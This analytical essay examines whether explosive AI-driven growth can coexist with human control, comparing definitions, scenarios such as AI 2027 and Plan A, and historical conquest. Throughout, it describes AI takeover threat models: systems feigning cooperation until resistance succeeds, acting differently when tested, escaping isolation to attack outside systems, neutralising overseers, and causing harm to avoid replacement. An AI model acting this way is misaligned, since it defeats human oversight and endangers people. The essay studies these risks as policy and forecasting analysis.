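The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios contained enough detail for a dollar estimate. Of those 12, eight were bounded, four were strict, and none were deviations. All four strict scenarios involved extinction.

The definition of control thus includes an economic measure. Stix and colleagues had sensible reasons for choosing it, though they call it an imperfect proxy and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives. Damage estimates are available and standardised, and for blackouts, pandemics and wars they rise as more people suffer for longer. They may be good enough for emergency planning.

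They work much less well for forecasting loss of control separately from growth. Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario gets the same score on both axes of the chart. The chart therefore can't show an expensive failure that ends within hours, or a permanent loss of control that costs almost nothing.

Economic growth would also change how the same failure is classified. Suppose an AI failure halts business in a city for a day and costs $1 billion, which makes it a deviation. If the economy then grew tenfold, the same failure would cost about $10 billion and count as a bounded loss of control, even though people could stop it just as easily.

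The chart's most important omission is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small handovers to AI. The chart could include only scenarios whose economic cost could be estimated, and Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain. Yet gradual disempowerment is the kind of loss that could most easily happen while the economy was booming.

### What people can no longer do

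Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is before discussing its loss. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway do not count, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Achieving a goal by luck does not count either, so someone who wins a fair lottery did not control the result.

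On this account, a person or organisation needs four things to be in control:

1. It can set goals and change them later.
2. It has a working control loop, which means that it can repeatedly observe what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
3. It has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Control theorists call this requisite variety.
4. The people and systems that do the work have goals that fit its own.

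People's ability to observe events and their capacity to judge them can fail separately. AI that selects people's news can distort what they observe. AI-generated fake evidence can overwhelm a court so that it can't judge its cases properly. The court then loses some control even though no AI has gained any. Conversely, people could keep control over the things they care about without directly controlling every AI system.

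Chin and colleagues conclude that loss of control depends more on what humans cannot do than on what AI can do. This helps identify cases that a dollar measure misses. For example, people who could no longer change their society's goals would fail the first requirement, even if they had plenty of everything and the economy was doing well.

Growth could hide that failure. A richer society can achieve more of its goals, such as better medicine, larger houses and more free time. That part of control would improve even as people lost the ability to set goals, and a survey asking whether they felt in control of their lives might show a rise.

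The definition is too broad for forecasting unless a question specifies who should be in control and of what. Chin and colleagues accept that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time, so "Will humans lose control?" would resolve as yes immediately. A forecaster could instead ask, for example, whether a particular parliament can change the rules that an AI system uses to award benefits, and have the change take effect within three months.

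### The point of no return

The point of no return is the time after which people have lost most of their ability to change how things turn out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined worldwide effort this year could reduce the chance of a permanent loss of control from 40 percent to 5 percent, but the same effort five years from now could reduce it only to 38 percent. The point of no return falls somewhere in those five years, even if no AI system has disobeyed anyone by then. There is still a 60 percent chance that things go well after that, but people can do little to improve the odds.

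A visible takeover could come much later, or never. An AI system that wanted to resist correction would have reason to cooperate until resistance was likely to succeed. People might not notice this, because AI models already often recognise when they are being tested, and in some experiments they behave differently when they do.

Dependence on AI can have the same effect without any hidden plan. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, such as a malfunction or a conflict between the AI's goals and its developers' intentions. Society might spend years in this state without damage. It passes the point of no return only when people can no longer realistically withdraw the permissions, perhaps because too few of them still know how to do the work themselves.

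Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar sequence that ends in permanent disempowerment, which they say is compatible with both survival and material prosperity. People transfer important authority to AI, their own influence weakens, and eventually they have no realistic way to get that authority back, though no step has to be a disaster.

The point of no return is very hard to date. A statistical agency can report that output grew 30 percent last year and later revise the figure, but whether people could still have changed course last year depends on what would have happened if they had tried. If they did try and failed, that would show the point had already passed, but not when. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" for this reason.

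Permanence is even harder to establish because it is a claim about the whole future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the weaker condition that regaining control would be "extremely costly", and experts can at least estimate how costly it would be now.

### Whose control

The definitions also differ on who has to lose control. If criminals steal a model and direct it successfully, its developer has lost control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not count this as loss of control, because the model is not outside "anyone's control", but a definition written from the developer's point of view might.

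Larger groups raise the same difficulty. "Human control" could mean control by all people, by elected governments, by one state or by a small group. If a foreign state secretly directs the AI that runs a country's power grid and army, that country's citizens and elected government have lost control, but humans are still in charge. In Chin and colleagues' framework, one always has to ask who is in control and at what level.

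The most important case is a ruler, or a small group, whose AI systems obey every order. Uuk and colleagues note that if an AI system robustly pursues its developer's objectives, the developer will keep control of it. Everyone else might be worse off as a result. Rulers have always had to worry that human soldiers and officials might refuse an order, and an obedient AI army would remove that check.

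It therefore makes sense to forecast control by a few separately from loss of control to AI. The first requires AI that obeys the wrong people, while the second usually involves AI that nobody can direct. Better techniques for making AI obedient should reduce the chance that AI escapes human control, but they could increase the chance that a small group uses AI to free itself from control by everyone else. A combined forecast might barely change after a breakthrough in these techniques, even though the probabilities of both outcomes had changed a lot.

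### Four test cases

These cases show how much the choice of definition matters:

1. **Revocable delegation.** A government lets AI run its electricity grid. Engineers can take over within a day and practise doing so every year.
2. **A rich population that cannot change course.** AI systems run the firms, the public budget and the food supply. Incomes are ten times higher than today. The systems follow the instructions people first gave them, but people can no longer revise those instructions, and switching the systems off would cause a famine.
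3. **A ruler with obedient AI.** One person directs AI systems that run the army, police and civil service. The systems never disobey, and nobody can remove the ruler.
4. **A rogue agent stopped within a day.** During a test, an AI agent breaks into outside computers against instructions, much as several did in 2026. Its developer shuts it down 20 hours later. The clean-up costs $3 million and nobody is hurt.

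The table applies the wording of each definition to the four cases.

| Definition | Revocable delegation | Rich population that cannot change course | Ruler with obedient AI | Rogue agent stopped within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Yes, as a passive loss | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes | No | Yes, if read literally |
| *Singapore Consensus* 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |
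| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues | No | Out of scope | No | Only a deviation |
| Chin and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, for everyone but the ruler | Yes, briefly |

All the definitions classify the first case the same way, but only because the engineers can actually take over. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A legal right to take back the grid would not be enough. If taking it back required 500 engineers and the utility had kept only 20, the first case would have started to turn into the second, even if the law stayed the same.

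The second case counts as loss of control under definitions based on people's ability to change course, but not under those based on damage or disobedience. It involves no single incident for California's law to cover, no loss for Stix and colleagues to put a monetary value on, and no broken instruction of the kind that the Senate bill mostly lists. A forecaster who wants to know whether people can lose control during a boom has to use a definition that includes this case.

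Only Chin and colleagues' definition captures the third case, because it allows one group to lose control while another gains it.

Whether the fourth case counts as loss of control depends on whether the loss has to be hard to reverse. By the Senate bill's definition, loss of control has already happened many times. A forecaster using the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would instead be estimating the chance of something that the report's contributors did not think AI could yet cause.

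## Fast growth with people still in control

Guyana has already had explosive growth under an ordinary government. Its economy grew about 63 percent in 2022, a rate that doubles output in 17 months. Growth averaged about 47 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the IMF. The boom came from offshore oil, which an ExxonMobil-led consortium began pumping in December 2019. Much of the 2022 growth came from a single floating production vessel that began operating that February.

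Guyana's voters, ministers and courts kept their powers throughout the boom. In 2020, when the economy grew by more than 40 percent, the governing coalition lost an election, contested the result for five months and then left office. The next government held an election on schedule in 2025. Companies cannot develop a new oilfield without a licence from the government. However, a 2016 contract limits the government's freedom by setting the state's share of the revenue, and ministers have declined to reopen it.

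Guyana's example therefore shows that a very high growth rate does not by itself remove control. It is weak evidence about AI, because the new vessel produced a great deal of oil but gave the government few extra decisions to check. AI would raise output by doing more of the thinking, so the number of decisions that someone ought to check would grow with output. Guyana could also buy its equipment and expertise from a much larger world economy, which the world as a whole cannot do.

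### Tools, agents and the gap between them

One way to keep people in charge of AI would be to build only tools. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, the RAND study, estimates what that choice would cost in growth. In "Tool World", AI helps people but never works alone. In "Agent World", AI can replace any worker or researcher and can make copies of itself. Both worlds start from the same economy in 2025:

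Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ω × N))^0.65

Y, K and A are output, capital and technology, as before, and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, each doing the work of ω people. Agents run on computing hardware, whose price falls by 15 percent a year, so their number can grow far faster than the human population. Technology improves through research in both worlds. A tool lets one researcher do the work of 1.1 to 1.9 researchers, whereas agents join the research workforce themselves.

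Many of these quantities are guesses, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values up to 2045.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.7 |

In Tool World, people stay in control, but the economy grows about as slowly as today's. Average growth in Agent World is also well below any explosive threshold, although it goes far higher in some simulations. People keep control there only because Sytsma assumes that someone has solved the safety problems. The difference between the two worlds therefore measures what the economy gains when AI can replace people, not how much growth people give up to stay in control.

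Tool World's low figure also depends on Sytsma's assumption that tools only speed up research. In the model, software that lets an accountant serve twice as many clients adds nothing directly to output. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", in which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, people stay "in the loop" for most of those tasks, and the economy booms.

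In Sytsma's simulations, growth barely improves when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they make up more than 90 percent, Agent World's growth advantage exceeds 30 percentage points a year by 2045. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But the simulations also differ in how many agents a given amount of hardware can run, which affects both growth and the share of agents in research. A high share may mostly be a sign that each agent needs little hardware. A country with such agents could reserve half its research posts for people and still grow quickly, because agents would do most of its other work.

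Sytsma's two worlds also combine the question of whether AI can replace a worker with the separate question of whether it acts independently. The engineer K. Eric Drexler distinguished them in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, a fixed budget and a deadline. One service might design a chip and another might test the design, and neither would have any goal beyond its own job. Developing better AI is also a collection of such tasks, so services could automate it without any single system pursuing long-term aims. People would choose the goals and approve the important plans.

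Drexler was writing about capabilities and did not model growth. But the growth models require only that AI can do the work, whether as one agent or as 10,000 separate services. If Drexler is right, an economy could have most of Agent World's growth without its agents. People could still make the decisions because no system would have both an overview of a large plan and the authority to carry it out. Services from different developers could also check one another's work.

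The arrangement could fail if customers prefer agents. Sytsma cites an argument by the independent researcher Gwern that agents outperform tools across many tasks and are more economically efficient. For convenience, a company might then gradually connect its bounded services into a system that plans and acts on its own.

AI systems that are meant to be isolated may also find ways to communicate. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The evaluator METR reported this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident is evidence against any plan that depends on isolation, but it is weaker evidence against having different developers' systems check one another,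 because all of these agents came from one company.

### Two endings with the same boom

In Agent World, people's control is a fixed assumption. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to varying control while holding growth fixed. It follows a fictional American company whose AI does most of its research. In September 2027, the company's staff find evidence that the AI, Agent-4, is working against them. The next month, a committee of executives and officials votes on what to do, and the story splits in two.

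| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| GDP growth in 2028 | "Stratospheric" | "Stratospheric" |
| New robots | A million a month by the end of 2028 | A million a month projected for mid-2028 |
| Who holds power | AI systems with their own goals | A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials |
| What follows | AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 | People settle the solar system under a US-dominated world government |

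Neither ending includes a percentage for GDP growth, but an appendix puts the acceleration at about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold. If the economy doubles every 20 years now, it would then double about every seven and a half months.

The descriptions of the two booms are almost word for word the same. In both, people lose their jobs but are happy about it, tax revenue soars and new medicines arrive every week. Someone living through 2028 could not tell from the economy which ending they were in. In the race ending, people probably lose their last chance to control their future in December 2027, while GDP is "ballooning" and the public mood is excellent.

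Comparing the two endings isolates control, but only as a thought experiment. Growth is similar in both because the same people wrote them from roughly the same premises. They wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible one, and then looked for the most likely way that people might stay in control. The comparison shows that explosive growth is compatible with either outcome, but it can't show that either is likely.

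In the slowdown ending, the company first stops Agent-4's copies from communicating freely, then catches them contradicting one another and shuts the system down. It replaces Agent-4 with a model that reasons in readable English. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, and its successor takes until January 2028 to match what Agent-4 could do in October. The company can accept this three-month delay because the US government gives it half of the world's AI computing power.

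Even then, the committee's control is precarious. By April 2028 the AI systems have written most of the tests and safety arguments that are supposed to show they are trustworthy. If the newest system had the wrong goals, the safety team couldn't know until it was too late. The humans remain in charge because the AI in the story is loyal.

Everyone outside the committee has much less control. Elections continue, and both main candidates receive equal help from the AI, but only because the committee votes to allow it. *AI 2027* compares the government to that of a poor country with giant oil fields, because almost all of the government's revenue will come from AI companies. AI Futures Project, the group behind both scenarios, now describes the two endings as extinction and "irreversible concentration of power". If that concentration is irreversible, the slowdown ending is an example of fast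 growth with people in control only in the sense that the committee is in control.

### Plan A and its speed limit

The group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes an attempt to keep far more people in control. The United States and China make their deal in 2029, and AI that surpasses people at everything arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Meanwhile, AIs at the level of top human experts do most of the work, and their number doubles once or twice a year. According to the scenario's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest.

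In this scenario, unlike the others, governments choose the growth rate. They cap it at one doubling a year through tradable limits on computing power, as Rodriguez and Cox explain, and the proceeds fund the dividend. AI Futures Project notes that output would grow even faster without the limits on AI and robots. People could have more growth but turn it down, which is good evidence that they are in control.

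Several safeguards are supposed to preserve that choice. Companies have to publish how they train their models, so outsiders can see what values the models are being given. Each country regulates its own companies, but every country can check on the others. These checks look feasible because about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres, and the checking equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new one. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so no single group owns all the best AI. If nobody has solved alignment by the planned date, the pause can continue indefinitely.

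The most unusual safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal breaks down, the countries destroy the data centres they have built since it began. Otherwise a renewed race would start with 10 or even 100 times more computing power and would be even harder to control.

Carrying out this threat would do more economic damage every year. If computing power doubled annually after 2029, about 98 percent of what existed in 2035 would be new and therefore marked for destruction. Destroying it would shut down most of an economy in which few people still worked. That prospect might deter cheating, since everyone would lose. But a population that cannot switch its AI off without this much damage has lost some control over it, even if a treaty gives it the right to do so.

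At 85 percent growth a year, the economy would become nearly 12 times larger during one four-year presidential term. Kokotajlo expects society to change more slowly than the AI, because people still think at human speed. But he expects society to change faster than people could manage alone, because they would consult AI assistants that think 100 times faster. Voters would then depend on AI for advice about how to govern AI. In the failures the group imagines, the monitoring often works but people ignore it. Regulators defer to the companies, or officials approve a safety argument because they want the project to succeed.

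The plan also might not produce fast growth. If Moll and Imas are right about the next 10 to 15 years, the safeguards might work perfectly and leave people in control of an economy growing at only 4 or 5 percent.

The group puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 percent risk of catastrophe even if they do. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. That range leaves out other ways people might keep control during a boom.

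### Rivals who supervise less

Competition is probably the most serious objection to all of these scenarios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful country grows 50 percent a year and a careless one grows 100 percent. If they start equal, the careless country is more than four times as large after five years. It could then buy more weapons and AI, and the careful country would have to copy it or submit. In *AI 2027*, fear of a Chinese company only two months behind helps persuade the committee to keep using Agent-4.

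Supervision may slow growth less than this suggests. If a factory takes a year to build, a week spent reviewing the plans adds only about 2 percent to the total time. Much of the growth in these scenarios comes from factories, robots and power stations, which take time to build anyway. A review may even increase growth overall if it prevents a disaster.

The saving is much smaller where speed decides the result, as in cyber defence or war. In the race ending, American commanders dislike taking humans out of the loop but do it anyway because they believe China is building terrifying new weapons. A country could have excellent supervision of civilian AI and still lose control through its armed forces.

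A leading country can also slow its rivals by slowing itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that limits on American companies would hold China back too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American algorithms. This works only while China is behind and depends on American progress. After that, a careful country would need an agreement it could verify. Verification would depend heavily on Plan A's estimate that nearly all the relevant computing power is in large data centres, because it would be much harder if efficient AI could run on small, scattered machines.

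### Control for a few

Another objection is that any control that survives will belong to very few people. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes how someone could use obedient AI to become a ruler. An executive could replace subordinates with loyal AI systems, then use their political advice to gain more power or prepare a military coup.

Guyana's 2020 election shows how much it matters that some people can refuse to cooperate. The losing side could not stay in office because judges, election observers and foreign governments insisted on a recount.

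Plan A would spread the technology among many companies and countries and make the values in each system public. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, committee members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, which protects them from each other but does little for anyone outside the committee. Publishing the values is the better safeguard, though it works only if someone can act on what is revealed. A commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that a government would leave superintelligence under private control. If a government seized the leading companies, it would undo much of the spread that Plan A calls for.

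### The price of delay

The last major objection is that the transition may be safe only if people give up much of the growth that makes it attractive. In Sytsma's model, having agents that can start copying themselves a year earlier is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP in the median simulation, though the estimates run from 20 to 380 percent. A year's delay would presumably cost about as much.

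This is a huge sum, but it may still be worth paying. Suppose people value avoiding a permanent loss of control at 30 years of current output, which seems low. A year's delay that cost 60 percent of GDP would then be worth it if it reduced the chance of that loss by at least 2 percentage points. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce it. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to solve alignment, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research.

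Slowing AI's capabilities also differs from slowing the economy. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's view that even freezing AI at its 2026 level would lead to a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years, as people found uses for the existing technology. Plan A delays superintelligence by a decade and still lets output double every year or so. The objection holds only if AI becomes uncontrollable before it becomes useful enough to cause a boom.

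### How control could last

Explosive growth with people in control therefore seems possible, but only if AI can do most of the economy's work before it becomes too capable for people to check. Plan A assumes that there is a gap between these two levels of capability and that governments can stop AI development within it.

People might stay in control during fast growth, because the growth models only require AI to match human workers. People already supervise experts who know more than they do by comparing their advice and testing their results. But AI workers could outnumber people and think much faster, so AI would have to do most of the checking. People would stay in control only if those AI checkers were honest, and limiting AI to expert level does not guarantee that.

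To stay in control, people would also need to be able to slow growth without losing essential services. A reassuring sign would be a government that had lowered its limit on computing power and kept those services running as growth slowed. Maintaining the skills and spare capacity to do this would cost money every year, and rivals would be tempted not to spend it unless they had agreed to the same limits.

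Even a small yearly risk adds up. If Kokotajlo's 15 percent chance of catastrophe were spread evenly over the 11 years from the 2029 deal to 2040, it would be about 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, the total chance would reach 37 percent by 2060. This is only an illustration, because the real risk would probably be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence. But people could expect to keep control for generations only if the yearly risk kept falling, and during a boom they would have to reduce it while the AI population doubled every year.

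## Loss of control without fast growth

People could lose control of AI while the economy grows at its usual pace. Daniel Kokotajlo set out the main argument for expecting this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He thinks forecasters should care most about the point of no return, and that it could easily come years before world economic growth speeds up.

### Two effects with separate delays

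His argument has four premises:

1. Faster growth would be an effect of advances in AI. Fusion power or space mining could in principle speed up the economy too, but Kokotajlo considers that unlikely within about 20 years.
2. A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of advances in AI.
3. The capabilities that produce one effect may differ from those that produce the other.
4. Each effect follows its capabilities after a delay, and the delays may differ as well.

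Kokotajlo therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects growth and the point of no return to arrive together. They have to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

People can lose control before growth accelerates, even if the technology for faster growth arrives first. In a hypothetical timeline, AI that could speed up the whole economy arrives in year 0, but companies need five years to design products, build factories and win customers. AI that could disempower people arrives in year 2 and needs only one year to do it. People lose control in year 3, and growth accelerates in year 5. Anyone waiting for the boom as a warning would get it two years too late.

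In general, people lose control first if the gap between the arrivals of the two kinds of AI is shorter than the difference between their delays. Here the gap is two years and the difference is four. Changing one number can reverse the order:

| | Growth accelerates | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Dates as above | Year 0 + 5 = 5 | Year 2 + 1 = 3 |
| AI products spread in one year | Year 0 + 1 = 1 | Year 2 + 1 = 3 |
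| Disempowering AI arrives in year 6 | Year 0 + 5 = 5 | Year 6 + 1 = 7 |

The first premise needs a qualification, because economic gains pay for better AI. If companies needed a worldwide boom to fund the most dangerous systems, growth would have to come before those systems. But companies can evidently develop AI a long way without one. By Furman's estimate, they have spent enormous sums on data centres while barely raising US GDP.

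Kokotajlo also says that uncertainty supports his view, which is only partly true. If the two dates were independent and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in the same 20 years, the chance of their falling within a year of each other would be about 10 percent. That supports his claim that growth is a poor proxy for the point of no return, but fast growth would still come first half the time. To show that loss of control is likely to come first, he needs specific reasons to expect a short delay before loss of control and a long delay before fast growth.

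In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo called it "reasonably likely" that loss of control would come before fast economic growth, but said nobody should be confident of it. Reviewing the essay later, he said that loss of control would probably come first and that most of the risk from AI lies in such scenarios.

He reinforces the argument with a dilemma. If all the important AI skills arrive at about the same time, AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and output speeds up only shortly after people have lost control. If the skills arrive separately, the ones that matter for growth could come before or after the ones that matter for power. Output is a poor guide to loss of control in both cases. In the first case, though, a forecaster who predicted the year of the boom would also be nearly right about the year people lose control, even though the boom itself would come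 too late to warn them.

### Ways to lose control in an ordinary economy

In Kokotajlo's first group of scenarios, AI takes over politically or militarily. He gives three reasons why this might be quicker than transforming the economy. First, the necessary skills may be easier to develop, since the order in which AI acquires skills has often surprised researchers. Second, new AI tends to cost too much to replace workers, as in his example of the $10,000-an-hour system, but one that costs $1 million a day could still be the power behind a political faction. A government could afford that $365 million a year, although it would be far too much to pay for an accountant. Third, wars and political struggles can be over in a year or two, whereas new products need testing and factories and have to overcome established competitors.

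At first, an AI system may only have to neutralise the people who would stop it, rather than take over anything. In 2020, Kokotajlo thought these people were a tiny group of researchers. To persuade officials that its safeguards had worked, the system could support the respected people who would probably be saying so already. Several AI systems with different goals might all have an interest in this, much as European empires conquered other peoples while fighting one another.

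Humans could do the same with AI that has no goals of its own. A company or government project that dismisses the risks might use its latest tools to win the argument about those risks, without anyone intending harm.

In something like a cold war, the great powers might also hoard AI by keeping most of the best research off the market. Economic output would then stay on trend even though the AI could speed it up. Hoarding does not cause a loss of control by itself, but it means that growth no longer shows how capable the AI has become. States would probably find it hard to keep hoarding for decades, because a rival that used its AI to build factories would eventually have more of everything, including weapons. However, a few years of hoarding might be enough time for humans to lose control without fast growth happening first.

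Public reasoning could collapse without any seizure of power. If AI persuasion tools made it much harder for people to agree on facts, they might be unable to solve AI safety and government problems in time. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people would lose the ability to observe and decide, which control requires. Almost none of this would appear in GDP, which would include the tools only as modest spending on software and advertising.

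Kokotajlo suggests that catastrophe may be easier to cause than faster growth. He wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. "Dozens" seems high, since only nine states have nuclear weapons, but he is right that destroying an economy is much easier than transforming one. People might misuse AI-designed weapons or release them by accident. An AI system might also cause a catastrophe as part of a blackmail attempt, or because it expected people to replace it with a system whose goals it opposed.

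Very fast research could produce the same order of events without these special circumstances. By the time the first inventions had spread widely enough to lift growth above 3 percent, researchers might have created several better generations of AI, one of which could need very little time to disempower people. This is the closest of his scenarios to the example with dates, and it seems the most general because it only requires research to move faster than construction.

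Kokotajlo argues that having several scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. This is true, but the scenarios are not independent. Most of them require AI that can outwit its supervisors, so several would fail together if that turned out to be very difficult. Someone could also write an equally long list of ways for growth to come first.

### Regulation that only dangerous AI can get past

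Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk that AI will kill everyone, debated Christiano's doubling test with him in an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died.

He thinks that rules and institutions already limit the economy more than technology does. Scientists could design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save 23 hours of a process that lasts years. Better AI would not make it legal to build more houses or let more workers cross borders. A company about to build an AI that ended the world could perhaps also build a true self-driving car, but everyone would be dead a few years before regulators approved the car for sale.

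AI would therefore have little effect on output until it was powerful enough to get around the rules, and AI that could do that could also overpower people. Bad behaviour would not necessarily build up gradually either, because a small increase in ability could produce a very large change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have reason to wait, because people might catch it, while one that could hide everything would have reason to act.

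Christiano replied that some governments would probably block new AI products, but that the whole world was unlikely to. He listed things AI could help make in large quantities, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Yudkowsky answered that all developed countries already reject open borders, and that their regulators' mistakes are almost perfectly correlated.

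Christiano's point resembles Erdil and Besiroglu's about worldwide coordination. But in Yudkowsky's scenario, regulation only has to hold growth back during the period between economically useful AI and dangerous AI, which could be a few years. Ordinary rules could do that in most rich countries, but probably not in every country that makes robots and solar panels. So Christiano's objection is a good one if that period is long.

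In the same exchange, Christiano called it "very likely" that world output would grow 10 percent in some year before AI ended the world, but added that this might come too late to help. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve but said it was compatible with his view. They considered a bet, but Yudkowsky could have won it only when the world ended.

They also disagreed about investment. Christiano imagined trillions of dollars going into AI, and Yudkowsky said his own view more or less ruled that out. The data-centre boom since then looks more like Christiano's forecast, but so far it has not produced the broad growth he expected to follow.

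### When no boom follows

In most of these stories, growth eventually accelerates. Kokotajlo describes one future in which it goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent after people have lost control. But growth might never accelerate, because an AI system or a small group that had secured its position might prefer a stagnant economy to one where new factories and laboratories could give its rivals resources.

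Output could also collapse, as it did for many of the peoples whom Europeans conquered. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, estimates that Mexico's population fell from 7.5 million in 1500 to 2.5 million in 1600, and that its output fell by 64 percent. During that century, Spain conquered the Aztec empire, and diseases that Europeans brought killed a large part of the population. World output rose by a third over the same period. All of Latin America had produced only about 3 percent of the world's output in 1500, so even total collapse there would have made little difference to the world figure.

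### Conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo uses the European conquests as a precedent for power changing hands before growth accelerates. By 1700, he says, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks that by then other peoples had passed something like a point of no return, because they could do little to stop Europeans from dominating the world.

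Maddison's estimates broadly support him about growth:

| Period | World growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 460 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 220 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 75 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 33 |

The growth rate roughly doubled after 1500, but an economy that takes 220 years to double in size would not have seemed to be booming to anyone alive at the time. These early figures are rough, and Maddison warned that the estimates for years before 1820 involve more conjecture than later ones.

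The precedent is weaker on how much Europeans conquered before growth accelerated. They had conquered about 35 percent of the globe by 1800, according to Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), and 84 percent by 1914, according to his *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*. More than half of the conquest by area therefore came after 1800, much of it during industrial growth. Kokotajlo writes that most of the conquest happened before growth accelerated, but these figures support only the weaker claim that much of it did.

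It is harder to say whether it was already too late for everyone else by 1700. Asia without Japan produced 58 percent of the world's output that year and still produced 56 percent in 1820. By 1913 its share had fallen to 22 percent. If Kokotajlo is right that it was too late by 1700, Asia's share of output showed no sign of it for more than a century. But the figures are equally consistent with China and India still having time to catch up in 1700 and failing to do so.

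Christiano also objected to the precedent because the conquerors' own economies may already have been speeding up, even if the world's was not. Kokotajlo takes this objection seriously. Maddison's figures imply that in the sixteenth century output grew about 0.8 percent a year in Britain and 1.1 percent in the Netherlands, against 0.3 percent worldwide, and both countries later built large empires. The objection holds for these later empires but not for those of Portugal and Spain, which made the first great conquests. Portugal's output grew no faster than the world's, and Spain's grew about 0.45 percent a year.

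The early conquests also involved small forces. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo points out that the Spanish had slow, primitive guns and mostly fought with swords. Each victory brought them allies for the next battle. Local allies made up about 98 percent of Cortés's army, and many of them wanted to be rid of the Aztecs. Kokotajlo infers that an AI system would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined in order to take it over.

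However, he chose famous successes. Perhaps a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas and starved, and Cortés and Pizarro each nearly failed. The Spanish also had a kingdom that could send reinforcements, while an AI acting against its developer might depend on that developer's computers.

Hoffman's research better supports the third premise, that power and growth can require different capabilities. Europe's rulers spent 40 to 80 percent of their budgets on war and became steadily better at making and using guns, fortifications and armed ships. Productivity in European farming, which also had highly competitive markets, barely grew over the same period. Hoffman adds that superiority in gunpowder weapons eventually contributed to the Industrial Revolution. If so, the seizure of power helped cause the growth that followed.

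Christiano once compared a slow AI takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At 100 times the original speed, the three centuries between Columbus's first voyage and the start of industrial growth would take about three years.

### Christiano's case for growth first

After discussing the essay with Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's main reason was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technology. Companies could deploy a new system across the economy in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one.

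This targets the fourth premise. In the example with dates, AI products take five years to spread. If they took less than three years, fast growth would come before loss of control.

Christiano also argued from profit in the essay that he and Yudkowsky were debating. He reasoned that if someone could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier. They could have used it to train a weaker system that could still transform the economy and earn enormous profits in the meantime. So the dangerous AI should arrive in a world that weaker systems have already changed.

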